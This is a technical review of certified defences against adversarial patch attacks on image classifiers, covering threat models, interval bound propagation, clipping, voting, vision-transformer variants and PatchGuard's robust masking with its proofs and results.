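# Certified defences against adversarial patches: small receptive fields, masking and the limits of their guarantees

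## Adversarial patches and what a certificate promises

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image that an attacker fills with pixels of their choosing to make an image classifier give the wrong label. The rest of the image stays the same. A certified defence is a classifier with a procedure that can prove, for a particular image, that no patch up to a stated size will change the label, wherever the patch is placed and whatever it shows. The attack dates from 2017 and the first certified defence against it from 2020.

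An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "banana" or "stop sign". The classifiers in this report are neural networks. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple fixed function to them. The last layer gives each label a score, and the classifier returns the label with the highest score. Engineers train the network by adjusting the weights until it gives the right labels on a large set of examples. Ordinary training does not limit how much a few strange pixels can change a score.

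Researchers compare classifiers on public collections of labelled photographs. ImageNet covers a thousand kinds of object and has a validation set of 50,000 images. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of it. CIFAR-10 also has ten classes, and its colour images are only 32 pixels on a side.

### Printed patches and stickers on signs

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it. VGG16, a standard ImageNet network, labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence.

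To design the sticker, Brown and colleagues pasted a trial patch into many photographs at random positions, sizes and angles. They calculated how a slight change to each patch pixel would alter the score for "toaster", changed the pixels in the direction that raised it, and repeated the process until the patch worked well on average. Because they averaged over many backgrounds, the patch also works in new scenes, so one person can design it and anyone with a colour printer can use it. They suspect that it works because of how the classification task is set up. A photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so training favours whatever is most conspicuous, and the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object.

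A patch that must work on any image and at any location has to be larger than one tailored to a single image and location. Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, repeated Brown and colleagues' experiment and also found that a patch covering 10% of the image made the network assign the attacker's label to over 90% of images. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, changed the output of another ImageNet network, Inception v3, with tailored noise on only 2% of the pixels, none of it over the main object.

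An attack on a road sign made the threat sound urgent. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and their classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the frames they sampled from a moving car. They had built the classifier, had full access to it, and cropped each picture to the sign by hand.

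Classifiers tested on their own are known to be vulnerable, but commercial cars have proved harder to attack, and how much harder depends on the car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four commercial car models against published attacks that hide a sign from the camera. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack method, car and the model used to design the patch, 28 had no effect, though attacks on certain functions worked every time. One likely reason for the failures is that these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, so an attack must succeed at every moment when the sign could be detected.

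### The threat model

A proof needs an exact statement of what the attacker may do, and that statement is the threat model. Write *x* for the original image and *p* for a grid of the same size that holds 1 inside the patch region and 0 elsewhere. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, describe the patched image as

x′ = (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ x″

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and x″ is any image at all. Outside the region the first term keeps the original pixels. Inside it the second term puts in whatever the attacker likes. The region *p* comes from a set *P* that the defender knows in advance, usually every position of one square of a given size, and A(x) stands for all the images x′ that the attacker can make from *x* in this way. The attacker also knows the network's weights and the whole of the defence, may put the patch on top of the object, and wins with any wrong label.

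For digital images, A(x) is finite but far too large to test exhaustively. A square patch of *n* × *n* pixels fits into an image of *m* × *m* pixels in (*m* − *n* + 1)² positions, so a 5 × 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image has 28² = 784 possible positions, which are easy to test. But the patch has 25 pixels with three colour values each, and each value has 256 levels, so there are 256⁷⁵ possible contents for each position, a number with 181 digits.

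A proof for square patches also covers a patch of any shape that fits inside an allowed square, because the attacker may leave some of the square's pixels unchanged. It doesn't cover several separate stickers, like those on the stop sign, unless a single allowed square contains them all. Attacks with distributed patches exploit this gap.

Most earlier work on adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a network err) assumed an attacker who may change every pixel, but each by no more than a small amount ε, so that a human notices nothing. Such changes are better suited to digital files than to physical objects. Eykholt and colleagues point out that a camera may fail to register very faint changes, and that someone tampering with a sign cannot control the background. A patch attacker may change pixels by any amount, but only within a small area, and does not try to hide the change. Each attacker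 can make images that the other cannot, so a proof of robustness to faint changes does not establish robustness to patches, or vice versa.

### Why good test results were not enough

The first defences against patches looked for features typical of a patch. Hayes's *Digital Watermarking* uses a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influence the network's answer. These pixels cluster around the patch in an attacked image, so the method blanks out any dense cluster. On clean images the dense cluster is often the object itself, and the defence caused errors on 12% of them. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) instead looks for blocks where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they do in adversarial noise, and smooths them. A patch covering about 2% of the image reduced Inception v3's accuracy from 75.6% to 11.0%, but with smoothing the accuracy under attack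 was 70.9%.

Both papers considered an attacker who knows about the defence. Hayes broke his own method, but only by letting the altered pixels lie scattered over the whole image instead of in one block. The defence then undid under 5% of attacks, down from 98%. Naseer and colleagues tried an attack that runs the image through the smoothing step but ignores that step when working out how to improve the patch. It succeeded on 18% of images, against 88% with no defence, and they concluded that their method resisted informed attackers.

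Chiang, Ni and colleagues overturned that conclusion in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020). They accounted for the smoothing step when computing each update to the patch. The cruder shortcut was enough against Digital Watermarking. They placed patches only in the corners of the image, so their attacker was weaker than the threat model allows. Accuracy on ImageNet was as follows.

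| Defence | Attacker | 42 × 42 patch | 52 × 52 patch | 60 × 60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Gradients Smoothing | ignores the defence | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | takes it into account | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital Watermarking | ignores the defence | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital Watermarking | takes it into account | 13% | 8% | 5% |

The shortcut that Naseer and colleagues used works best when a defence leaves the image nearly unchanged. Smoothing changes the image most at the patch, which is probably why their attack did so badly and the defence looked so good. Any defence's accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper limit on its accuracy under the best possible attack, and nobody knows how far below that limit the true figure lies until someone finds a better attack. A certificate gives a lower limit on the same figure.

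### What a certificate states

A certified defence has two procedures. The first takes an image and returns a label. The second takes a clean image x and its correct label *y*, and tries to prove a guarantee about the first procedure's output for every x′ in A(x). *PatchDEMUX* (2025) notes that researchers use this second procedure only for evaluation. In certified recovery, a successful proof guarantees that the defence returns *y* for every x′ in A(x). Certified detection is weaker because it guarantees only that the defence either returns *y* or raises an alarm, which rules out undetected wrong labels but may leave the user without an answer.

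Clean accuracy is the share of unpatched test images that the defended classifier labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of these test images for which the proof succeeds. In a recovery defence, it can never exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker may leave the region's pixels unchanged, so *x* itself belongs to A(x). Computing certified accuracy involves no attack, and the figure holds for every attack within the threat model, including those not yet invented.

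Suppose a defended classifier labels 84 of 100 test images correctly and certifies 62 of those 84. No allowed patch can change the labels of the 62. The classifier mislabels 16 images even without an attack, and the remaining 22 have the right label but no proof. Some of the 22 may be just as safe as the certified images, with a proof method too coarse to show it, while others may be easy to attack. Accuracy under the best possible attack is therefore between 62% and 84%. If a researcher finds working patches for 9 of the 22, the upper bound drops to 75%. Failing to find any would leave it at 84%.

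The gap can be much wider than this. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tests PatchCleanser, a defence that covers parts of the image and compares the resulting predictions, on German traffic signs with a patch of 2.4% of the pixels. With an ordinarily trained network, the defence labelled 96.1% of clean images and 74.6% of attacked ones correctly, but certified only 4.8%. Training the network on partly covered signs changed the three figures to 93.7%, 85.7% and 60.0%. Attacks do not necessarily succeed on the 95% of images that the first network left uncertified. The 74.6% is not a reliable measure of robustness either, because Saxena and colleagues designed their patches against the undefended network and placed each at one random location.

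An attacker who can choose which image to tamper with will pick one of the 38 without a proof, so certified accuracy is not the chance that a given image is safe from a determined attacker. The guarantee also covers only the threat model, which excludes a slightly larger patch, a second patch, or a faint change across the whole picture. A change of camera angle falls outside it too, because it produces a new image *x* that needs its own proof. In use, nobody supplies the correct label, and the image may already have a patch on it when it arrives. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, and others treat this problem separately.

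### The first certified defence

Chiang and colleagues broke the older defences, then built one with a proof by adapting interval bound propagation, which tracks ranges of values through a network. The method considers one patch location at a time. Each pixel inside the patch gets the interval [0, 1], since it could take any value in that range, and every other pixel gets an interval of zero width at its actual value. A layer with weights *W* and offsets *b* turns intervals with midpoints *m* and half-widths *r* into intervals with midpoints *Wm* + *b* and half-widths |*W*|*r*, where |*W*| holds the absolute values of the weights. If a function never decreases, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, the method applies it to both ends of each interval. The image passes for this location if, at the last layer, the lower end of the correct label's score interval is at least as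 high as the upper end of every other label's. The image is certified if it passes for every location.

The bounds are valid but loose, because each interval covers the worst case for its own number even when those worst cases could never happen together. Chiang and colleagues trained their networks to keep the intervals narrow, which lowered accuracy on unattacked images. A CIFAR-10 network that reaches about 89% with normal training had 65.8% clean accuracy and 51.9% certified accuracy against 2 × 2 patches. Against 5 × 5 patches, the figures were 47.8% and 30.3%.

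Computing time was the other obstacle. Training the larger network on every patch location would have taken almost 15 days, so Chiang and colleagues trained on a sample of locations and checked all of them only at the end. That check takes one pass per location, which means 784 passes for a 5 × 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image and 66,564 for a 42 × 42 patch on the 299 × 299 images that Inception v3 takes. They thought the method "unlikely to scale to ImageNet".

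## How a small receptive field limits the damage, and how clipping and voting use that limit

Three defences from 2020, Clipped BagNet, de-randomized smoothing and PatchGuard, use classifiers in which a patch can reach only a small share of the internal features. Their proofs therefore only need to cover the last step, where the classifier combines those features into one score per class, instead of tracking intervals through every layer of the network.

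Most image classifiers of that time were convolutional networks. A convolutional layer computes each cell of its output grid from a small square of cells in the grid below, often 3 × 3, using the same square of weights, called the kernel, at every position. After many such layers, the network has a coarse grid called the feature map. Each of its cells is a local feature, which is a list of numbers. The receptive field of a local feature is the region of the input image that can influence it. An attacker who changes only pixels outside that region cannot change the feature, whatever the network's weights are.

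The network usually ends by averaging the local features and applying a final linear layer to the average. Averaging is also linear, so the network would get the same result by applying the layer to each local feature first and then averaging. In that order, each local feature has a score for every class, called its class evidence, and a local prediction, which is the class with the most evidence.

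### Why a small patch changes the whole prediction

Xiang and colleagues used local predictions to find out why patches work so well. They attacked ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, with a patch that covered 3% of the pixels. They tried five random locations on each image and kept the best result. They used 5,000 validation images from ImageNet and the full validation sets of the two smaller collections.

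| | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong local predictions, clean images | 59.9% | 15.3% | 27.0% |
| Wrong local predictions, attacked images | 84.4% | 56.4% | 67.0% |
| Increase in percentage points | 24.5 | 41.1 | 40.0 |
| Wrong final predictions, attacked images | 99.9% | 99.1% | 95.5% |

The width of the receptive fields is part of the explanation. In ResNet-50 each field measures 483 × 483 pixels, while the ImageNet photographs in this test measured 224 × 224. A field extends 241 pixels from its centre in every direction, so each one covers the whole photograph, and a patch anywhere can influence every local feature.

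The pixels in a receptive field don't all have equal influence, which helps to explain why many local predictions survived. With two layers whose kernels are three cells wide, a final cell depends on a row of five pixels. The middle pixel enters the cell's calculation by three routes, its neighbours by two each and the outermost pixels by one each. With a third layer and seven pixels, the numbers of routes are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. A patch near the edge of a receptive field therefore tends to have little effect. But this is only a tendency, so a proof still has to cover every feature the patch can reach.

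The other part is the size of the values that a patch can produce. On ImageNette, 43.6% of local predictions were still right under attack, but fewer than 1% of final predictions were. Xiang and colleagues plotted the class evidence in attacked images and found extremely large values for the wrong class, and in an average a few huge values outweigh many moderate ones. Without the plots, the gap could also be explained by the wrong local predictions agreeing on one class and outnumbering the right ones. *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern in patches designed to work on any image. These usually produce feature vectors with very large norms, meaning that the numbers in them are large overall.

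A defence needs both narrow receptive fields and a limit on how much each feature can affect the result. If the fields are narrow but the network takes a plain average, a few corrupted features can decide the result. Capping the values doesn't help much while the patch can reach every feature, because the attacker can push all of them to the cap.

### Two ways to get small receptive fields

One way to keep the receptive field small is to use smaller kernels. A kernel three cells wide widens the receptive field by two cells of the grid it reads, and a 1 × 1 kernel doesn't widen it at all. The width of those two cells in pixels depends on the earlier layers. If an earlier layer kept only every second position, neighbouring cells are two pixels apart, so the same kernel adds four pixels.

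*Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) lists the kernels of its ImageNet networks, so their receptive fields can be calculated. The smallest network has 3 × 3 kernels at only four depths. The first two read grids with cells one pixel apart, and each adds two pixels to the receptive field's width. The third reads cells two pixels apart and adds four pixels, and the last reads cells four pixels apart and adds eight. Starting from a single pixel, the field is 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 17 pixels wide.

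Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge had already built such a network, BagNet, in 2019, by replacing many of ResNet-50's 3 × 3 kernels with 1 × 1 kernels. They wanted people to be able to interpret its decisions. BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33 are named after the widths of their receptive fields in pixels. Each piece of evidence in BagNet-17 comes from a region 17 pixels wide, so people can easily check which parts of a photograph led to the label. BagNet-17 puts the right ImageNet label among its top five about as often as AlexNet, a network from 2012.

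The other way is to cut the image into crops and have an ordinary network, the base classifier, label each one separately. The output for each crop serves as a local feature, and the crop is its receptive field. Any network can be the base classifier, because it receives only the pixels inside the crop. The drawback is that each crop needs its own pass and the number of crops grows with the image's resolution, whereas a network with small kernels computes all its local features in a single pass. With either method, each feature carries less information than one with a wide field. In *Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Xiang and Mittal give this as the reason these defences lose clean accuracy.

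### How many features a patch can reach

Consider one dimension first. A patch covers *p* neighbouring pixels and each receptive field covers *r*. Neighbouring fields start *s* pixels apart, a distance known as the stride. If the patch starts at pixel *a*, it ends at *a* + *p* − 1. A field that starts at pixel *b* ends at *b* + *r* − 1. The two overlap exactly when

*a* − *r* + 1 ≤ *b* ≤ *a* + *p* − 1.

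This range contains *p* + *r* − 1 whole numbers. Fields start only at every *s*-th pixel, so the number of them that start inside the range is at most

w = ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. In two dimensions the same count applies across and down, so a square patch can corrupt at most a window of *w* × *w* local features. Xiang and colleagues reach the same formula by looking for the worst position of the patch.

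For BagNet-17 on a 224 × 224 image, *r* is 17 and *s* is 8, and the feature map has 26 × 26 = 676 features. A 32 × 32 patch, which covers 2% of the image, gives *w* = (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6, so it can change at most 36 features, or 5.3% of them. The same patch can change at most 64 features with BagNet-33 and 25 with BagNet-9.

Enlarging a small image doesn't reduce the share of features a patch can affect. BagNet works poorly on 32-pixel images, so Xiang and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 pictures to 192 × 192 pixels. This also enlarges a 5 × 5 patch to 30 × 30, which can still affect a 6 × 6 window of the 22 × 22 feature map, or 7.4% of its cells.

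### Why the count alone proves nothing

Suppose every one of BagNet-17's 676 features gives a photograph of a cat 10 points of evidence for "cat" and none for "dog". The network adds up the points, which ranks the classes in the same order as averaging. A patch corrupts 36 features, and the other 640 still give 6,400 points for "cat". If the attacker can set each corrupted feature to 0 for "cat" and 178 for "dog", then "dog" gets 6,408 points and wins. Even a single corrupted feature could change the label if its evidence for "dog" went above 6,750.

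Pixel values have limits, so the evidence has a maximum too. But finding it would require bounding the network's output over every possible patch, which interval propagation does only loosely. It is easier to change how the classifier combines the features. A secure aggregation is a rule that bounds the effect of a limited number of corrupted features, whatever their values. PatchGuard's robust masking does this by removing the features with the most evidence for each class, while clipping and voting keep every feature and limit how much each can contribute.

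### Clipping

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Clipped BagNet*, put a limit on each local score before adding the scores up. As Xiang and colleagues describe the method, it replaces a score *u* with

tanh(0.05*u* − 1)

where tanh is an S-shaped function whose values always lie between −1 and 1. A score of 0 becomes −0.76, a score of 10 becomes −0.46 and a score of 20 becomes 0. The attacker's 178 becomes almost exactly 1, and raising it to a million would gain next to nothing.

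For the proof, let *k* be the number of features the patch can corrupt from one possible position, and let δ be the predicted class's lead over its closest rival when the clipped scores of all the other features are added up. The attacker can't change δ. At worst, each corrupted feature scores near −1 for the predicted class and near 1 for the rival, which reduces the lead by slightly less than 2, so all *k* together reduce it by less than 2*k*. If δ is greater than 2*k*, the predicted class stays ahead whatever the patch shows. When this holds for every position and the predicted class is correct, the image counts towards certified accuracy.

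In the photograph of the cat, each clean feature now adds about 0.30 to the lead for "cat". The 640 features outside the patch's reach give a total lead of about 192, and the attacker can reduce it by at most 2 × 36 = 72, so Clipped BagNet certifies an image that the plain average leaves open to attack. An image with a smaller cat may not be certified. If the cat fills only 200 of the clean features and the rest give no evidence for either class, the lead is about 60, which is less than 72.

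Clipping also discards information from clean images, which hurts networks with small fields more. When Xiang and colleagues restricted all local scores in undefended networks to between 0 and 5, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNette fell only from 99.6% to 99.0%, but BagNet-17's fell from 95.9% to 87.9%. On CIFAR-10, BagNet-17's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 64.5%. They explain that in a network with small fields only a few local predictions are right, and these need large scores to outweigh the many wrong ones. The effect is stronger on CIFAR-10 because a small piece of one of its images often contains too little for even a human to recognise.

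### Voting

Voting is stricter, because each local feature can add at most one point to any class, however strong its evidence. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) developed such a vote from randomized smoothing, a family of defences that classify many randomly altered copies of an image and return the most common answer.

Levine and Feizi's earlier method kept a few randomly chosen pixels in each copy and blanked out the rest. It was meant for attackers who may change a limited number of pixels anywhere in the image. It is less effective against patches, because scattered pixels are more likely than a block of pixels to include part of the patch. In their example of an 8 × 8 image with a 3 × 3 patch, four pixels chosen independently include at least one from the patch 46% of the time. A 2 × 2 block overlaps the patch in only 16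 of 64 positions, or 25%. On CIFAR-10, the earlier method certified at most 13% of images against a 5 × 5 patch, while keeping whole columns certified about 58%.

Keeping a connected region also removes the need for random sampling. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, the older method worked best when it kept 45 pixels, which the defender can choose in about 4 × 10⁷³ ways. That is too many to try, so the defender samples some and gets a guarantee that holds only with high probability. But a vertical band of fixed width has only as many possible positions as the image has columns. Levine and Feizi can therefore classify every band and count the votes exactly, which is why their method is called "de-randomized".

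The proof for voting resembles the one for clipping. Suppose the bands are *s* pixels wide and the patch is *m* × *m*. A band starts at every column, and bands that run past the right edge continue from the left. By the argument behind the window formula, with a stride of 1, the patch overlaps *k* = *m* + *s* − 1 bands. The attacker can take at most *k* votes from the leading class and give at most *k* to any rival, so the lead shrinks by at most 2*k*.

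For ImageNet, Levine and Feizi used bands 25 pixels wide on images 299 pixels wide, with a 42 × 42 patch. The patch overlaps 42 + 25 − 1 = 66 of the 299 bands, so the attack can reduce the lead by up to 2 × 66 = 132 votes. A lead of 133 is always enough. A lead of 132 could end in a tie, which the defence settles in favour of the class listed first, so 132 is enough if the leading class is listed before the rival.

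The number of votes the winning class needs for certification depends on how the other votes are split. If every band casts one vote and only two classes get any, the winner needs 216 of the 299. If the remaining votes are spread over many classes, with none getting more than 15, 148 are enough. An exact count can use this information, whereas the usual method with random samples assumes that every vote not given to the leading class went to a single rival. It also has to allow for sampling error. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's column method certified 50.4% of the validation images with random samples and 57.4% when they counted all the bands.

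The base classifier votes for every class whose score passes a threshold, so a band can cast several votes or none. Abstaining matters on MNIST, where many bands are entirely black and a forced vote would be a guess. The threshold raised the best certified accuracy on the MNIST validation images from 22.2% to 53.2%. It made little difference on CIFAR-10, where almost every band shows something.

The defender can also save time by skipping bands, as Xiang and colleagues suggest for crops in general. Using every tenth band on the 299-pixel image leaves 30 bands, and by the formula the patch can reach ⌈66/10⌉ = 7 of them. That is 23% of the votes, compared with 22% when all the bands are used, but each vote is a larger share of the total.

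The proof for vertical bands doesn't depend on the patch's height, so a certificate against a 42 × 42 patch also covers a stripe 42 pixels wide that runs from the top of the image to the bottom. The defence is weakest against wide, flat patches. When Metzen and Yatsura tested the CIFAR-10 version against patches of various shapes with an area of 24 pixels, certified accuracy fell close to zero for patches 24 pixels wide and 1 high, or 12 wide and 2 high. If the bands are 4 pixels wide, a patch 24 pixels wide overlaps 27 of the 32 bands, so a certificate needs a lead of at least 54 votes, but no class can get more than 32. A patch 12 pixels wide overlaps 15 bands, so the vote has to be almost unanimous. Levine and Feizi's method also works with square blocks, which depend less on the patch's shape but need one pass for every pixel position.

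### Checking each location separately

The 2*k* rule for voting ignores where the votes are. An example from Xiang and colleagues shows the loss. Eleven local predictions stand in a row, with C for correct and W for wrong:

C C W C C W C C W C C

Eight votes are correct and three are wrong, a lead of 5. If the attacker can corrupt any three neighbouring votes, the rule requires a lead of more than 6, so the image fails certification. But every group of three neighbours contains one wrong vote, so the attacker can flip only two correct votes, and the correct label still wins six to five.

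For each allowed patch position, BagCert, the defence in Metzen and Yatsura's paper, leaves out the votes within the patch's reach and checks whether the correct class leads by more than *k* among the rest. A lead that large is sufficient because at worst all *k* corrupted features vote for the rival and none for the correct class. In the row of eleven, any position leaves six correct votes and two wrong ones, so the lead is 4, which exceeds the *k* of 3.

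Any image that passes the 2*k* rule also passes this test. The *k* features within reach can contribute at most *k* to the original lead, so if the total lead is above 2*k*, the features outside have a lead of more than *k*. Some images pass this test but fail the 2*k* rule, as in the row of eleven. On CIFAR-10 this test certified about 3 percentage points more images with the same networks, and on ImageNet it raised certified accuracy from 18.9% to 22.9%. It takes hardly any extra time when the affected features form a rectangle, because a table of running totals gives the sum for every position at once.

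Clipped BagNet already applies this finer test, although its threshold is also written as 2*k*. Its margin δ excludes the features the patch can affect, and the factor 2 arises because the scores range from −1 to 1. If they ranged from 0 to 1, the same condition would be a lead greater than *k*. In de-randomized smoothing, the lead includes the votes the attacker may change, and the factor 2 accounts for both the votes the leading class loses and the votes its rival gains.

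BagCert gets its votes from a network with small kernels instead of from bands, so one pass produces all the votes. The last layer turns each local score into 1 if it is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Because the receptive fields are square, flat patches harm BagCert less than they harm defences that use vertical bands. On CIFAR-10 with a receptive field of 7 pixels, a 5 × 5 patch can affect 121 of 1,024 features, and a patch 24 pixels wide and 1 high can affect 210. Metzen and Yatsura's preferred network certified at least 40% of images for every patch shape they tried.

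Metzen and Yatsura also trained the network for the certificate, which Clipped BagNet and de-randomized smoothing don't do. The step from 0 to 1 makes this difficult, because a slight change in a score usually leaves the vote unchanged, so training can't tell which way to adjust the weights. They keep the step when computing the votes but replace it with a smooth curve when computing the adjustments. Training rewards increases in the correct class's lead only until it reaches a chosen share of all the features. They preferred a share of one half, or 512 of the 1,024 features on CIFAR-10, which is about the lead the 2*k* rule requires against a 10 × 10 patch. The same network can be checked against smaller patches without retraining, and a lower target generally gives higher clean accuracy.

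### Vision transformers

The proof for bands holds for any base classifier. Levine and Feizi used ResNets, but a network that labels the bands more accurately will produce larger leads, while the number of bands that a patch can reach stays the same. Smoothed ViT and ECViT, both published by 2022, take advantage of this. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes both as de-randomized smoothing with a vision transformer as the base classifier.

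A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also records the square's position. Its layers use self-attention, which updates each token with a mixture of all the tokens, weighted by their contents. Every feature can therefore depend on the entire image from the first layer on. If a transformer received the whole photograph, a patch could influence all its features, as in ResNet-50. De-randomized smoothing blanks out everything but one band before the network receives the image, so a patch outside that band cannot influence any feature, however wide the network's receptive fields are.

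A large receptive field is useful when the classifier sees only a tall, narrow band of the image and the rest is blank. A convolutional network with 3 × 3 kernels needs many layers to combine information from the top and bottom of the band, while self-attention can do so in one. A convolutional network also applies its kernels to the blank area, and along the edges of the band it mixes real pixels with blank ones.

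Smoothed ViT drops the tokens that are entirely blank. It can do this because the remaining tokens still carry their positions, whereas a convolutional layer needs a complete grid. For example, cutting a 224 × 224 image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. A band 25 pixels wide touches two or three columns of squares, so the transformer processes only 28 or 42 tokens. Self-attention compares every token with every other, so even 42 tokens require less than 5% of the comparisons needed for the full image.

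ECViT also restricts the transformer's self-attention to tokens within the same band, and adds a training stage that prepares the network to recognise objects from bands.

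## Robust masking of features: PatchGuard's algorithm and proof

Unlike clipping and voting, PatchGuard's robust masking deletes some of the evidence before it compares the classes. A patch can affect only the features in one small window, so any evidence it adds that is large enough to change the label must be concentrated there, where the defence can find and delete it.

Xiang and colleagues presented PatchGuard at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2021. On all three image datasets, the better of its two versions certified more images than any earlier defence they compared it with. Later methods have overtaken it, and *PatchDEMUX* names PatchCleanser as the leading certified defence in 2025.

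### The algorithm

The defender needs a network with small receptive fields and two settings. The first is the size of a window that covers every feature the largest allowed patch can reach. For BagNet-17 and a 32 × 32 patch, the window formula gives 6 × 6 features. The second is a threshold *T* between 0 and 1. Robust masking then goes through the classes one at a time:

1. Take the class's evidence in every local feature and replace negative values with zero.
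2. Add up the evidence inside the window at every possible position, and find the position with the largest sum.
3. Divide that sum by the class's total evidence. If the share is greater than *T*, delete the evidence in that window. Otherwise delete nothing.
4. Add up the evidence that remains. This is the class's score.

The defence returns the class with the highest score.

Each class gets its own mask, so the deleted windows can be in different places. In a photograph of a cat, the mask for "cat" might fall on the cat's face, while the mask for "dog" falls on whatever part looks most like a dog. Xiang and colleagues set *T* to 0 by default, so every class with any evidence loses the window with the most evidence for it, whether or not the image has a patch.

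### The most a wrong class can score

Take one wrong class and one position of the attacked window, which contains all the features the patch can change. Let *t* be the class's evidence outside this window and *e* its evidence inside, both after negative values have become zero. The attacker chooses *e* but can't change *t*. If robust masking deletes a window with evidence *e*′, the class scores

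*t* + *e* − *e*′.

Xiang and colleagues prove that for any *T* below 1 this score is at most *t*/(1 − *T*). Their proof has four cases.

- **The mask deletes the attacked window.** Then *e*′ equals *e*, and the score is exactly *t*.
- **The mask deletes a window with no attacked features.** The method picks the window with the most evidence, and the attacked window was one of the candidates. So *e* is at most *e*′, and the score is at most *t*.
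- **The mask overlaps part of the attacked window.** Let *q*₁ be the clean evidence it deletes, *q*₂ the attacked evidence it deletes and *q*₃ the attacked evidence it misses. Then *e* = *q*₂ + *q*₃ and *e*′ = *q*₁ + *q*₂. Again *e* is at most *e*′, so *q*₃ is at most *q*₁. The attacked evidence that survives is no larger than the clean evidence that the class loses, and the score is at most *t*.
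- **The mask deletes nothing.** Then no window holds more than a share *T* of the total, so *e*/(*t* + *e*) ≤ *T*. Rearranging gives *e* ≤ *tT*/(1 − *T*), and the score *t* + *e* is at most *t*/(1 − *T*).

When *T* = 0, the upper bound is *t*, the class's evidence outside the attacked window, so the patch cannot raise the score above *t*. The bound is 2*t* when *T* = 0.5 and grows without limit as *T* approaches 1.

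In this example, there are ten features in a row, the window covers two features and *T* = 0. A wrong class has 2 points of evidence in each feature, so *t* is 16. The patch reaches two neighbouring features in the middle of the row. The table shows three possible attacks.

| Evidence put into the two attacked features | Total before masking | What the mask deletes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 36 | both attacked features, 20 points | 16 |
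| 1 and 1 | 18 | two clean features, 4 points | 14 |
| 10 and 0 | 26 | the 10 and its clean neighbour, 12 points | 14 |

Replacing each 10 in the first row with a million would still give 16.

### The certification test

A patch can also remove evidence for the true class, so the proof needs a lower bound on that class's score. With *T* = 0, the attacker does best by reducing the true class's evidence in the attacked window to zero. Robust masking then removes the window with the most true-class evidence among the remaining features. The lower bound is the true-class evidence left after both removals.

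When *T* is 0, the attacker can't benefit from raising the true class's evidence instead to move the mask to a more harmful place. The mask always removes the window with the most evidence, so the true class's score after masking is the lowest that removing any one window could leave. Adding evidence can't lower the score left by removing any window.

To certify a clean image with a known label, the test computes a lower bound on the true class's score and an upper bound on each wrong class's score for every possible position of the attacked window. It certifies the image unless an upper bound exceeds the lower bound for the same position. The published test therefore accepts exact ties, which is safe only if the classifier settles ties in favour of the true class.

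In the row of ten, suppose the true class has 3 points per feature, 30 in all. The patch can erase 6 points and the mask deletes another 6, so the floor is 18. A wrong class with 2 points per feature has a ceiling of 16, so the test certifies the image. If the wrong class had 2.5 points per feature, its ceiling would be 20 and the test would reject the image. Without an attack, the true class would still score higher, 24 to 20. To change the prediction, the attacker only has to erase the true class's evidence in two features, which lowers its score to 18.

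With *T* = 0, one attack can simultaneously push the true class's score to its lower bound and a wrong class's score to its upper bound. Apart from ties, the test is therefore exact for an attacker who can set the corrupted features to any values. Real attackers can only change pixels, and perhaps no pixels produce the feature values they need, so some images that fail the test may be safe.

The test also requires little computation. The network processes the clean image once, and the rest is addition and comparison, repeated for each of the 441 positions that a 6 × 6 window can take on BagNet-17's feature map.

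The same bounds can prove a weaker guarantee, that the correct label stays among the five highest-scoring classes. This holds if, at every patch position, at most four wrong classes have upper bounds above the correct class's lower bound. On ImageNet, with a patch covering 1% of the pixels, certified accuracy rises from about 32% for the top class to 55% for the top five.

### Thresholds between 0 and 1

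A higher threshold leaves most clean images unmasked, which might improve clean accuracy. Xiang and colleagues tested this on ImageNette, using BagNet-17 and a patch covering 2% of the pixels. A false detection occurs when the method finds a suspicious window in a clean image.

| Threshold *T* | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 86.7% | 100% |
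| 0.2 | 94.2% | 79.9% | 22.9% |
| 0.4 | 95.3% | 68.0% | 0.7% |
| 0.6 | 95.5% | 38.7% | 0.05% |
| 0.8 | 95.5% | 6.2% | 0% |
| 1 | 95.5% | 0% | 0% |

Setting *T* = 1 turns masking off, because no window can contain more than 100% of a class's evidence. This raises clean accuracy by half a percentage point but removes every certificate, since a wrong class's score then has no upper bound.

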